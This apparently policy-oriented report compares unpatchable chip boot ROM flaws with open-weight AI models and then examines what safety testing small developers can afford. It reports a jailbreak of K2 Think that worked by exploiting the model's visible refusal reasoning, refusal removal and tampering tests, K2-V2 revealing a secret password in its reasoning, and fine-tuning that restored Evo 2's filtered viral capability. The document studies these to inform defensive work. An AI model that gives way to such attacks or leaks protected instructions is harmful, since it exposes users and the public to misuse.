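On September 27, 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on the boot ROM in Apple's A5 to A11 chips. It exploits a use-after-free, a bug in which a program keeps using memory it has released, so an attacker can fill that memory with their own data. The affected devices included every iPhone from the 4S to the X and many iPads. MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) put the number of devices in the hundreds of millions.

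The A5 dates from 2011, so chips with the flaw had been on sale for eight years. Apple had already removed it from the A12, which came out in 2018. According to axi0mX, Apple provided the clue in the summer of 2018, when it repaired the same mistake in a later, updatable part of the boot code. Anyone who compared the old and new versions could see what had changed. A repair can therefore draw attention to a flaw in copies that nobody can repair, and open-weight developers run the same risk when they describe what a new version fixes.

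The consequences for iPhone owners were fairly mild. In a security warning for the CERT Coordination Center, Hatleback, Dormann and Manion gave checkm8 a base severity score of 5.6 out of 10. An attacker had to connect the phone to a computer and put it into a special recovery mode, and restarting the phone undid the attacker's changes. The attacker also couldn't read data protected by the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, without the owner's PIN or fingerprint.

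Apple could still strengthen the parts around the boot ROM. In 2020, the developers of checkra1n, a tool based on checkm8, reported that iOS 14 had added a defence on the newer affected chips. A phone started from recovery mode would crash if its Secure Enclave then received a request to decrypt the user's data. The developers found a way around this on one generation of chips, but on the A11, users had to remove their passcode before using the tool. The defence made the flaw less useful against a stolen phone, but the only certain remedy Hatleback and colleagues could offer was to replace the device.

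### The Tegra X1 and the Nintendo Switch

The Nintendo Switch uses Nvidia's Tegra X1 chip, which has a USB recovery mode for loading the first software in the factory and rescuing broken devices. Temkin explains in *Vulnerability Disclosure* that the boot ROM let the connected computer decide how much data to copy when answering certain requests. If that amount was too large, the copy overwrote the memory that determined what the processor ran next. The code also lacked several standard defences against such errors, apparently to keep it simple and save space.

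The flaw affected other products with the chip, including the Nvidia Shield and Google's Pixel C, according to Tom's Hardware's *Reported Nvidia Tegra X1-Based Vulnerability Affects Every Nintendo Switch Made To Date*. Temkin also demonstrated it on an older chip from 2014, so it had existed for at least four years before it became public in April 2018. A rival group, fail0verflow, called it "so obvious that multiple people have independently discovered it" in *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit*. The group had given Google 90 days' notice, but someone else published the flaw two days before the deadline.

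Nvidia had prepared for mistakes in its boot ROM by giving the chip a few patch slots, areas of one-time-programmable memory where a manufacturer can store small corrections. When the processor reaches a faulty instruction, it uses the correction instead. But the last step of production permanently locks these slots, and Temkin could not propose a fix for consoles already sold. The lock is useful because an attacker who could write to the slots could also make permanent changes.

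Nintendo used the slots to fix new consoles. By July 2018, buyers were reporting units that resisted the attack, and a revised chip was on its way, according to Engadget's *Nintendo reportedly closes 'unpatchable' flaw in new Switch units* (2018). Notes on the console's internals by the hobbyist site SwitchBrew show that the fix replaced a different correction in one of the slots. Shaikh's *New Nintendo Switch Units Can’t Be Exploited via the “Fusée Gelée” Hack* puts the number of vulnerable consoles already in use at well over 15 million, while TechRadar's *Nintendo Switch hardware patch reportedly found in brand new units* repeats a forum user's estimate of nearly 20 million.

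The need for physical access did little to protect Nintendo, because the attacker was usually the Switch's owner, who wanted to run unapproved software or pirated games. Nintendo could ban people caught playing pirated games online, but it could not detect the attack itself, which need not alter the console's built-in storage. Early consoles gained in value. IBTimes UK's *PS5 Jailbreak Now Possible After ROM Keys Leak* recalls that buyers sought out the unpatchable models second-hand, much as an attacker would prefer the old version of an AI model to a safer successor.

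### Newer cases

In June 2026, the security firm Paradigm Shift published another attack on Apple's boot ROM. *Introducing usbliter8* (2026) describes a flaw in the A12 and A13 chips and in two Apple Watch chips, the S4 and S5. The flaw existed because an attacker could make the USB controller, designed by Synopsys, write data to the wrong place in memory, and because Apple had misconfigured the protection around that memory.

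Apple's A12 and A13 chips, which have a boot ROM flaw disclosed in 2026, followed the chips affected by checkm8, the 2019 flaw. *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the A11 has the 2019 flaw but not the 2026 one because its USB software resets the memory address after every packet. The A12 has the 2026 flaw but not the 2019 one. The A13's boot ROM, unlike the A12's, used a defence called pointer authentication, which made the attack more complicated but didn't prevent it.

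| Flaw | Oldest chip known to have it | Became public | What an attacker needs | First products without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| checkm8 | Apple A5 (2011) | September 2019 | The device and a computer | A12 chips (2018) |
| Tegra recovery mode | Tegra K1 (2014) | April 2018 | The device and a computer | Tegra X2 chips; new Switch consoles only from mid-2018 |
| usbliter8 | Apple A12 (2018) | June 2026 | The device and a small circuit board | A14 chips (2020) |

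Apple told SecurityWeek, as reported in *New Exploit Bypasses Apple's Boot Defenses, Affects Millions of iPhones*, that it had fixed the flaw in newer products years before and that the attack doesn't give access to files, photos or messages. Paradigm Shift agrees that the attack doesn't directly break the Secure Enclave but thinks it opens new ways to attack it. Despite the fix in newer chips, Apple was still selling a product with a flawed one, the HomePod mini speaker, which has an S5 chip, according to iDrop News' *A New Exploit Exposes a Permanent Flaw in Older iPhones*.

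Boot ROM problems affect more than phones and consoles. *Critical bug in Qualcomm modems* (Laskov, 2026) describes how two researchers took full control of a Qualcomm chip from a family used in cars, heavy trucks and many connected devices.

The PlayStation 5 case involves secrets, not faulty code. At the end of 2025, someone published what appeared to be the console's boot ROM keys. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* treats the leak as alleged and explains that the keys could help people decrypt and study the program that the boot ROM loads. Sony can put different keys into new chips but can't change those in consoles already sold. Despite its headline, the IBTimes UK article doesn't show that the leak alone makes a jailbreak possible, and Notebookcheck's *Sony faces an unfixable PS5 vulnerability as BootROM keys are dumped* says it does not. (On a console, a jailbreak means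 removing the maker's restrictions on what software can run.)

PlayStation 5 jailbreaks spread in 2026, but the one that *PS5-Jailbreak oder PSN?* (Frank, 2026) describes relied on flaws in updatable software. In October, Sony closed those flaws and required the update for access to its online network, so owners had to choose between the jailbreak and online play. *Sony Patches PS5 Again* (Harper, 2026) reports that hackers were breaking new versions almost as fast as Sony could release them. Sony was not clearly winning, but its online service gave owners a strong reason to install each fix.

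### How designers prepare for mistakes

Chip designers have learned to put as little as possible in the unchangeable part. A rough calculation shows why this works:

*flaws that can never be fixed = lines of fixed code × flaws per line × share of flaws that testers miss*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a boot ROM has 20,000 lines of code with one flaw per 1,000 lines, and testers find 90% of the flaws before manufacture. Two permanent flaws remain. If the designers move 15,000 of those lines into an updatable program, the expected number of permanent flaws falls to 0.5. With testing alone, they would have to find 97.5% of the flaws to get the same result. Real flaws are not spread so evenly. All three flaws in the table were in the handling of USB connections, so a designer gains most by removing complicated features like that one. Such features are hard to remove because a device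 with damaged software needs some working way to load a replacement.

OpenTitan, an open-source security chip that Google and the non-profit lowRISC helped to create, follows this rule closely. The boot ROM of its first chip, Earl Grey, is only 32 KiB. It checks and starts a second program, the ROM extension, which is stored in rewritable memory and does much of the remaining work. Caliptra, a security component that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia designed for data-centre chips, similarly divides the work between its ROM and what its designers call "first mutable code".

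Making the second program updatable could also let an attacker reinstall an old version with a known flaw, because that version still has a valid signature. Designers prevent this with fuses, tiny components that a chip can change once and never change back. Caliptra can use fuses to record the lowest version number it should accept. After an important repair, the manufacturer can raise that minimum so that the chip will no longer start the older program. Fuses can also cancel a leaked signing key, provided the designers included a spare key.

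Outside reviewers can look for mistakes before a chip is manufactured. The security firm NCC Group reviewed Caliptra for Microsoft in 2023, before version 1.0, and both projects publish their designs so that anyone can examine them. Caliptra's developers also wrote its ROM in Rust, a programming language that prevents most errors of the kind behind checkm8 and the Switch flaw. But reviews can miss flaws. Apple's platform security guide says its security team audits and tests products during development and after release, and the A12 still reached customers with a permanent flaw.

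Mathematical proof can go further than testing or review. In *Model Checking Boot Code from AWS Data Centers*, Cook, Khazem and colleagues (2018) proved that the initial boot code in Amazon's data centres is memory safe, meaning that it never reads or writes memory it shouldn't. They used the program CBMC, which translates code into a logical formula and searches for any input that would cause a forbidden memory access. If the search covers every case and finds none, no such input exists, whereas passing a series of tests can only show that the failure rate is below some limit.

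Boot code controls hardware by reading and writing particular memory addresses, and a separate file determines where everything is placed in memory. Cook and colleagues extended CBMC to handle both.

A proof like this covers only the property its authors chose, and holds only under their assumptions. Checkm8 and the Switch flaw both violated memory safety, so a complete proof of the same kind should have exposed them. It might well have missed usbliter8 if the authors had assumed that the USB hardware worked properly, because in that case the hardware itself wrote to the wrong place. Memory safety also doesn't guarantee that the code checks signatures correctly, which would need a separate proof.

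### How well does the comparison hold?

Chip makers and open-weight developers cannot repair what people already have, but both can improve what they supply next. Open-weight developers have one advantage, since an honest user can switch to the new version without buying anything.

Most of the other differences favour the chip makers. The code they cannot change is tiny. The file for gpt-oss-120b, at 60.8 GiB, is about two million times the size of OpenTitan's boot ROM. A boot ROM also has a fairly exact specification, which is to run the next program only if its signature is valid. Nobody has defined harmful help from a language model as exactly, and the same answer about a software flaw may help a defender or an attacker. Researchers have proved limited properties of small neural networks, for example that slight changes to an image won't change how a network labels it, but this is far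 from proving that a large model will never help someone build a weapon.

Attacking many phones also takes more work than spreading an altered model. Someone using usbliter8 has to get hold of each phone. If each attack took five minutes, a million phones would take more than 80,000 hours. Someone who removes a model's refusals does the work once, and a million other people can download the result.

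Requiring physical access protects a device only when the attacker isn't its owner, as with a stolen phone. An honest business that runs an unaltered model is in a similar position to the phone's owner. Outsiders can't change its copy of the weights, but they can attack from anywhere by sending text, so the business is easier to reach than a phone. A criminal who downloads a model is more like the Switch owner, with complete control of the copy and as much time as they like.

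Chip makers also keep some control after the sale. Apple changed how the Secure Enclave behaved on phones whose boot ROM it couldn't change, and Sony used its online network to persuade people to update. An open-weight model has no separate part that its developer can still update, no fuse that stops old weights from running, and no need for an online account. Hardware also goes out of use as batteries fail and manufacturers end support, whereas a copied file can last indefinitely.

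An honest business can copy part of the chip makers' design by treating the weights as the permanent part and keeping everything around them in software it can update. The limits it sets on the model's tools should work even if an attacker controls the model completely, just as the Secure Enclave still protects data when someone has taken over the boot ROM. Before release, the developer should therefore test and document the surrounding software along with the weights.

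To protect the public, developers could keep the unchangeable part small by leaving dangerous knowledge or skills out of the weights, as they try to do when they filter pretraining data. Chip designers make the equivalent choice when they decide which functions to put in the ROM, well before they send the design to a factory.

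## How much testing can small and academic developers do?

Apple and OpenAI can pay specialists to look for flaws before a release. Many open-weight models come from universities, non-profits and volunteers, who have far less money for this and also can't patch their models afterwards. They can still afford some useful tests, and money is not always the main obstacle.

### What the tests cost

An automated test suite is the cheapest option. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on a language model from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, describes one with 14,700 prompts from 72 datasets. If each answer is 2,000 tokens long and four H100 chips together produce 1,000 tokens a second, the suite would take about eight hours. It would cost about $65 at $2 an hour for each chip, the rate used earlier for gpt-oss.

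Tampering tests cost more. A single script can run TamperBench, but covering all the attacks and settings that Hossain and colleagues tried takes 360 runs per model. If each run on a small model took an hour on one chip, at $2 an hour, the total would be $720.

Human time is much more expensive. Reflection AI used 1,500 hours of red-teaming by contractors, which would cost $75,000 at an assumed $50 an hour. To match the attacker in OpenAI's worst-case study, who had a seven-figure budget, a developer would have to spend on the same scale.

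| Test | Size | Rough cost | What else the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated safety suite | 14,700 prompts | $65 | An engineer and public datasets |
| Tampering tests on a small model | 360 runs | $720 | An engineer who knows fine-tuning |
| Red-teaming by contractors | 1,500 hours | $75,000 | Staff to brief the testers and act on the results |
| Worst-case fine-tuning | Adding dangerous skills | $1 million or more | Specialist data and experts in each subject |

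These estimates are rough, but the differences between them are very large. The last column may matter more than the prices. A computer science department can borrow chips from a university cluster, but it may not know a virologist who can judge whether an answer is dangerous, and owners of the best biology test questions often keep them private.

*Deep Ignorance*, a project that involved the non-profit EleutherAI, showed that filtering pretraining data also takes little compute compared with training. But a small developer still needs someone who knows which data to remove.

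### What developers report

Two surveys give some idea of how common testing is. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, and 75.2% had fields that dealt with safety. But that figure is based on a search for safety-related terms, not test results, and many cards contain only a general warning that the model "may generate harmful content", so the share that reports an actual test is probably a good deal lower. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones.

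Casper and colleagues looked at reports on the ten most-downloaded model families of 2025, taking one family from each developer. Six reports mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, and only the one for gpt-oss described tampering tests. The report on LLaDA-8B, a university model, mentioned none of the five kinds of safeguard in the survey. Developers may have done work they didn't report, and the survey left out ordinary tests of refusals. Still, Alibaba, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia could easily have paid for tampering tests and didn't report any either, so lack of money can't be the main reason such tests are rare.

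Some academic developers do fairly well by comparison. Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle, publishes the OLMo models along with their training data. *EvalCards* (2025) criticised the documentation of one OLMo 2 model for reporting safety as an average over six datasets. Users couldn't tell whether the model was weak on toxicity or on bias, and they had no process for reporting flaws. The paper on the next generation, *Olmo 3* (2025), compares models on individual safety benchmarks. Ai2 also added four benchmarks that it had not used during development, which makes the results more convincing.

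The Swiss universities behind Apertus, a family of open models with up to 70 billion parameters, have gone further. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a three-stage safety check with a manual review that can block a release. The team also gave outside evaluators copies of the model with its refusals suppressed, which few companies have done for an open-weight model.

### K2 Think

MBZUAI and the technology company G42 announced K2 Think, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on September 9, 2025 (MBZUAI, 2025). Alex Polyakov of the security firm Adversa AI got past its safeguards the same day, according to *UAE's new K2 Think AI model jailbroken hours after release* (Çıtak, 2025).

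K2 Think showed users its full reasoning, including the rule that had led it to refuse a request, so Polyakov could learn from each refusal and adjust the next attempt. SecurityWeek's *UAE's K2 Think AI Jailbroken Through Its Own Transparency Features* reports that the model eventually gave instructions for hotwiring a car. That harm is fairly minor, but Adversa AI thought the same approach could get the model to produce almost anything.

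The developers had tested the model, and their paper, *K2-Think* (2025), gives its results on 100 cases from each of 23 public benchmarks. A score of 1 means that every response was safe. The model averaged 0.83 on direct requests for harmful content and 0.72 on jailbreaks, but it scored only 0.47 on refusing to help with cyberattacks, 0.37 on one kind of indirect jailbreak and 0.35 on keeping its instructions secret. So 2,300 cheap test cases had already shown that the model was weak against indirect attacks and tended to reveal its instructions. The developers wrote that they were working to improve the public service, but those improvements would not help anyone who had downloaded the weights.

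Testing with a fixed list of prompts can't reproduce an attack by someone who reads the model's reasoning and adapts to it. One experienced outsider did this within hours, so even a small developer could probably have paid for a similar attempt before release. The developer would also have needed time to retrain the model afterwards, which a team in a hurry to publish may find harder to spare than the tester's fee.

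The same university tested its next model, K2-V2, more widely. The model gave the desired response to 86.41% of the prompts in the larger suite. The developers also checked its reasoning separately from its answers, and found that it sometimes wrote out a secret password while reasoning about whether to reveal it. Results varied widely between datasets. The model scored only 0.11 on a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, because it refused so many of them, and more than half of the low-scoring datasets consisted of jailbreaks.

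Small developers can't expect their models to become harder to jailbreak just by becoming more capable. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a speaker from FAR.AI reports that one recent model took the team more than seven hours to break, but attributes such progress to effort and investment rather than to smarter models.

### Evo 2

A specialised model may be risky in one subject even if it is small and useless for everything else. Evo 2 learned from DNA sequences much as a language model learns from text. Its developers, led by the non-profit Arc Institute, left viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) out of the training data to make misuse harder. They then tested the model's predictions about mutations in human viruses, and took its poor performance as evidence that it had learned little about those viruses.

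Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested whether outsiders could restore the missing ability. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on public viral sequences, holding some back each time, and measured how well it predicted the held-back sequences and how well its mutation scores matched laboratory results. They also checked whether its internal activations contained information about how deadly different influenza strains are in mice.

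When the researchers held back one species and trained the model on others from the same genus, it took 50 training steps to predict the missing species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training data. Those steps took 0.72 hours on an H100 chip, which would cost less than $2. Training helped less when they held back a whole genus. In one virus family, 1,000 steps reduced the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a sequence, by about 20%, but in another family even 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

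Fine-tuning for 28.9 hours (about $58) raised the average correlation between Evo 2's predictions about mutations and laboratory results from 0.034 to 0.164, where 1 would be a perfect match. Wei and colleagues reached 0.159 without fine-tuning by fitting a simple statistical model to Evo 2's activations, so the developers' test of the model's outputs had underestimated what it had learned. The activations also predicted the deadliness of influenza strains with a correlation of up to 0.46. Part of that correlation has little to do with biology, since the same method reached about 0.26 with an ordinary Llama chat model that had no special training on DNA.

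These results count against the filter, but they aren't evidence of a serious danger. A correlation of 0.164 is weak, and it only brought Evo 2 close to ESM 2, an unfiltered protein model that people could already download. By this measure, restoring the ability adds little risk. Wei and colleagues studied one model, had data on deadliness only for influenza A, and did not test whether Evo 2 could generate viral proteins. They say their findings don't show a real-world threat.

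The study also shows that expert staff can be a larger cost than computing. The main fine-tuning run would cost less than a textbook, but the paper has 13 authors from five organisations, including biosecurity specialists at SecureBio. They have published their code, so the next laboratory to release a DNA model can repeat the tests with far less work.

Some gaps in a model's training data are not intended as safeguards. *GENERator* (2025) describes another DNA model trained without viral genomes, but only because its developers chose to focus on eukaryotes. They suggest adding viruses in future work. If they do, a new version could gain the ability that Evo 2's developers tried to prevent, without anyone having decided to remove a protection.

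### Sharing the work

Small developers can avoid most of the engineering by using shared tests. *AILuminate* (2025), from the industry consortium MLCommons, provides prompts, a written standard for judging the answers, an automated evaluator and a grading scheme. *DeepSight* (2026) combines more than 20 safety datasets in one toolkit. *ViroBench* (2026) compares DNA models, including Evo 2, on tasks involving viruses.

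Questions from public tests get into training data, which makes the tests less reliable. When the Apertus team checked its own data against 595 benchmarks, it flagged 9,114 examples in one multilingual dataset and estimated that about 71% of them were translated test questions. A developer who doesn't check may report a good score that comes partly from memorised answers. Somebody therefore has to keep a private set of questions and test other developers' models on them.

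Public institutes are well placed to do this testing. To evaluate Kimi K3, CAISI used a simulated company network of about 20 computers and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No university team would build that for a single release. But an institute with limited staff will start with the most capable models. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody yet has the infrastructure to test the thousands of published models.

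Small developers could also pool their money to hire testers. If a team costs $400,000 a year and can examine 20 models in that time, each developer would pay $20,000 per model for testers who have seen the same mistakes elsewhere. Grants of computing time are easier to arrange but would usually help less, since computing is a small part of the cost of most of these tests. They would help more when a developer has to retrain a large model because of a problem the tests found.

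A 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, a terrorism journal published at West Point, proposes that specialists in each field build public safety benchmarks and that developers test resistance to abliteration before an open release. The benchmarks would give small developers what they most lack. The abliteration test would take few resources, but nearly every model would fail it. The article also proposes extending legal duties to companies that host other people's models, since these companies usually have more staff than a university laboratory.

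### Which open models must be tested under EU law?

The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It exempts developers of open-source models from preparing the technical documentation, including test results, that other developers must keep for regulators and give to companies building on their models. To qualify, a developer must let anyone use, change and share the model, and must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. Exempt developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

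The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The law presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them (including with adversarial tests), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, even if the weights are open. Chae and colleagues note that California's law on frontier models sets its threshold ten times higher.

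A common estimate shows who is affected:

*training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

A model with 70 billion parameters, like the larger Apertus, would reach the 10²⁵ threshold after about 24 trillion tokens. One with 7 billion would need about 240 trillion. Most academic models therefore stay below the threshold, and EU law doesn't require their developers to run adversarial tests. Evo 2 probably isn't a general-purpose model, because the Commission's guidelines concentrate on models that generate language, images or video. The framework by Tse and colleagues has a similar gap because it covers only general-purpose models close to the frontier, to avoid burdening the wider open ecosystem.

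### Do small models need much testing?

Light rules are reasonable for most small language models. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes a broad consensus that people should judge open releases by their marginal risk, and a university chatbot that is weaker than dozens of downloadable models adds very little risk. An automated test suite, a day or two of manual attacks and an honest model card would give most users the information they need. A business that plans to connect the model to its email should ask for more testing, because a small model can leak a password as easily as a large one.

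The argument fails for a specialised model that is the best of its kind, because there is no stronger alternative and the amount of computing used in training is a poor guide to what the model can do in its own field. Two criteria would identify such models better than a size threshold: the model is better than anything already public at a task that could cause serious harm, or its developers left out data for safety reasons. If a model meets either one, its developers should ask outside specialists to try fine-tuning it before they publish the weights. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 only after its release.
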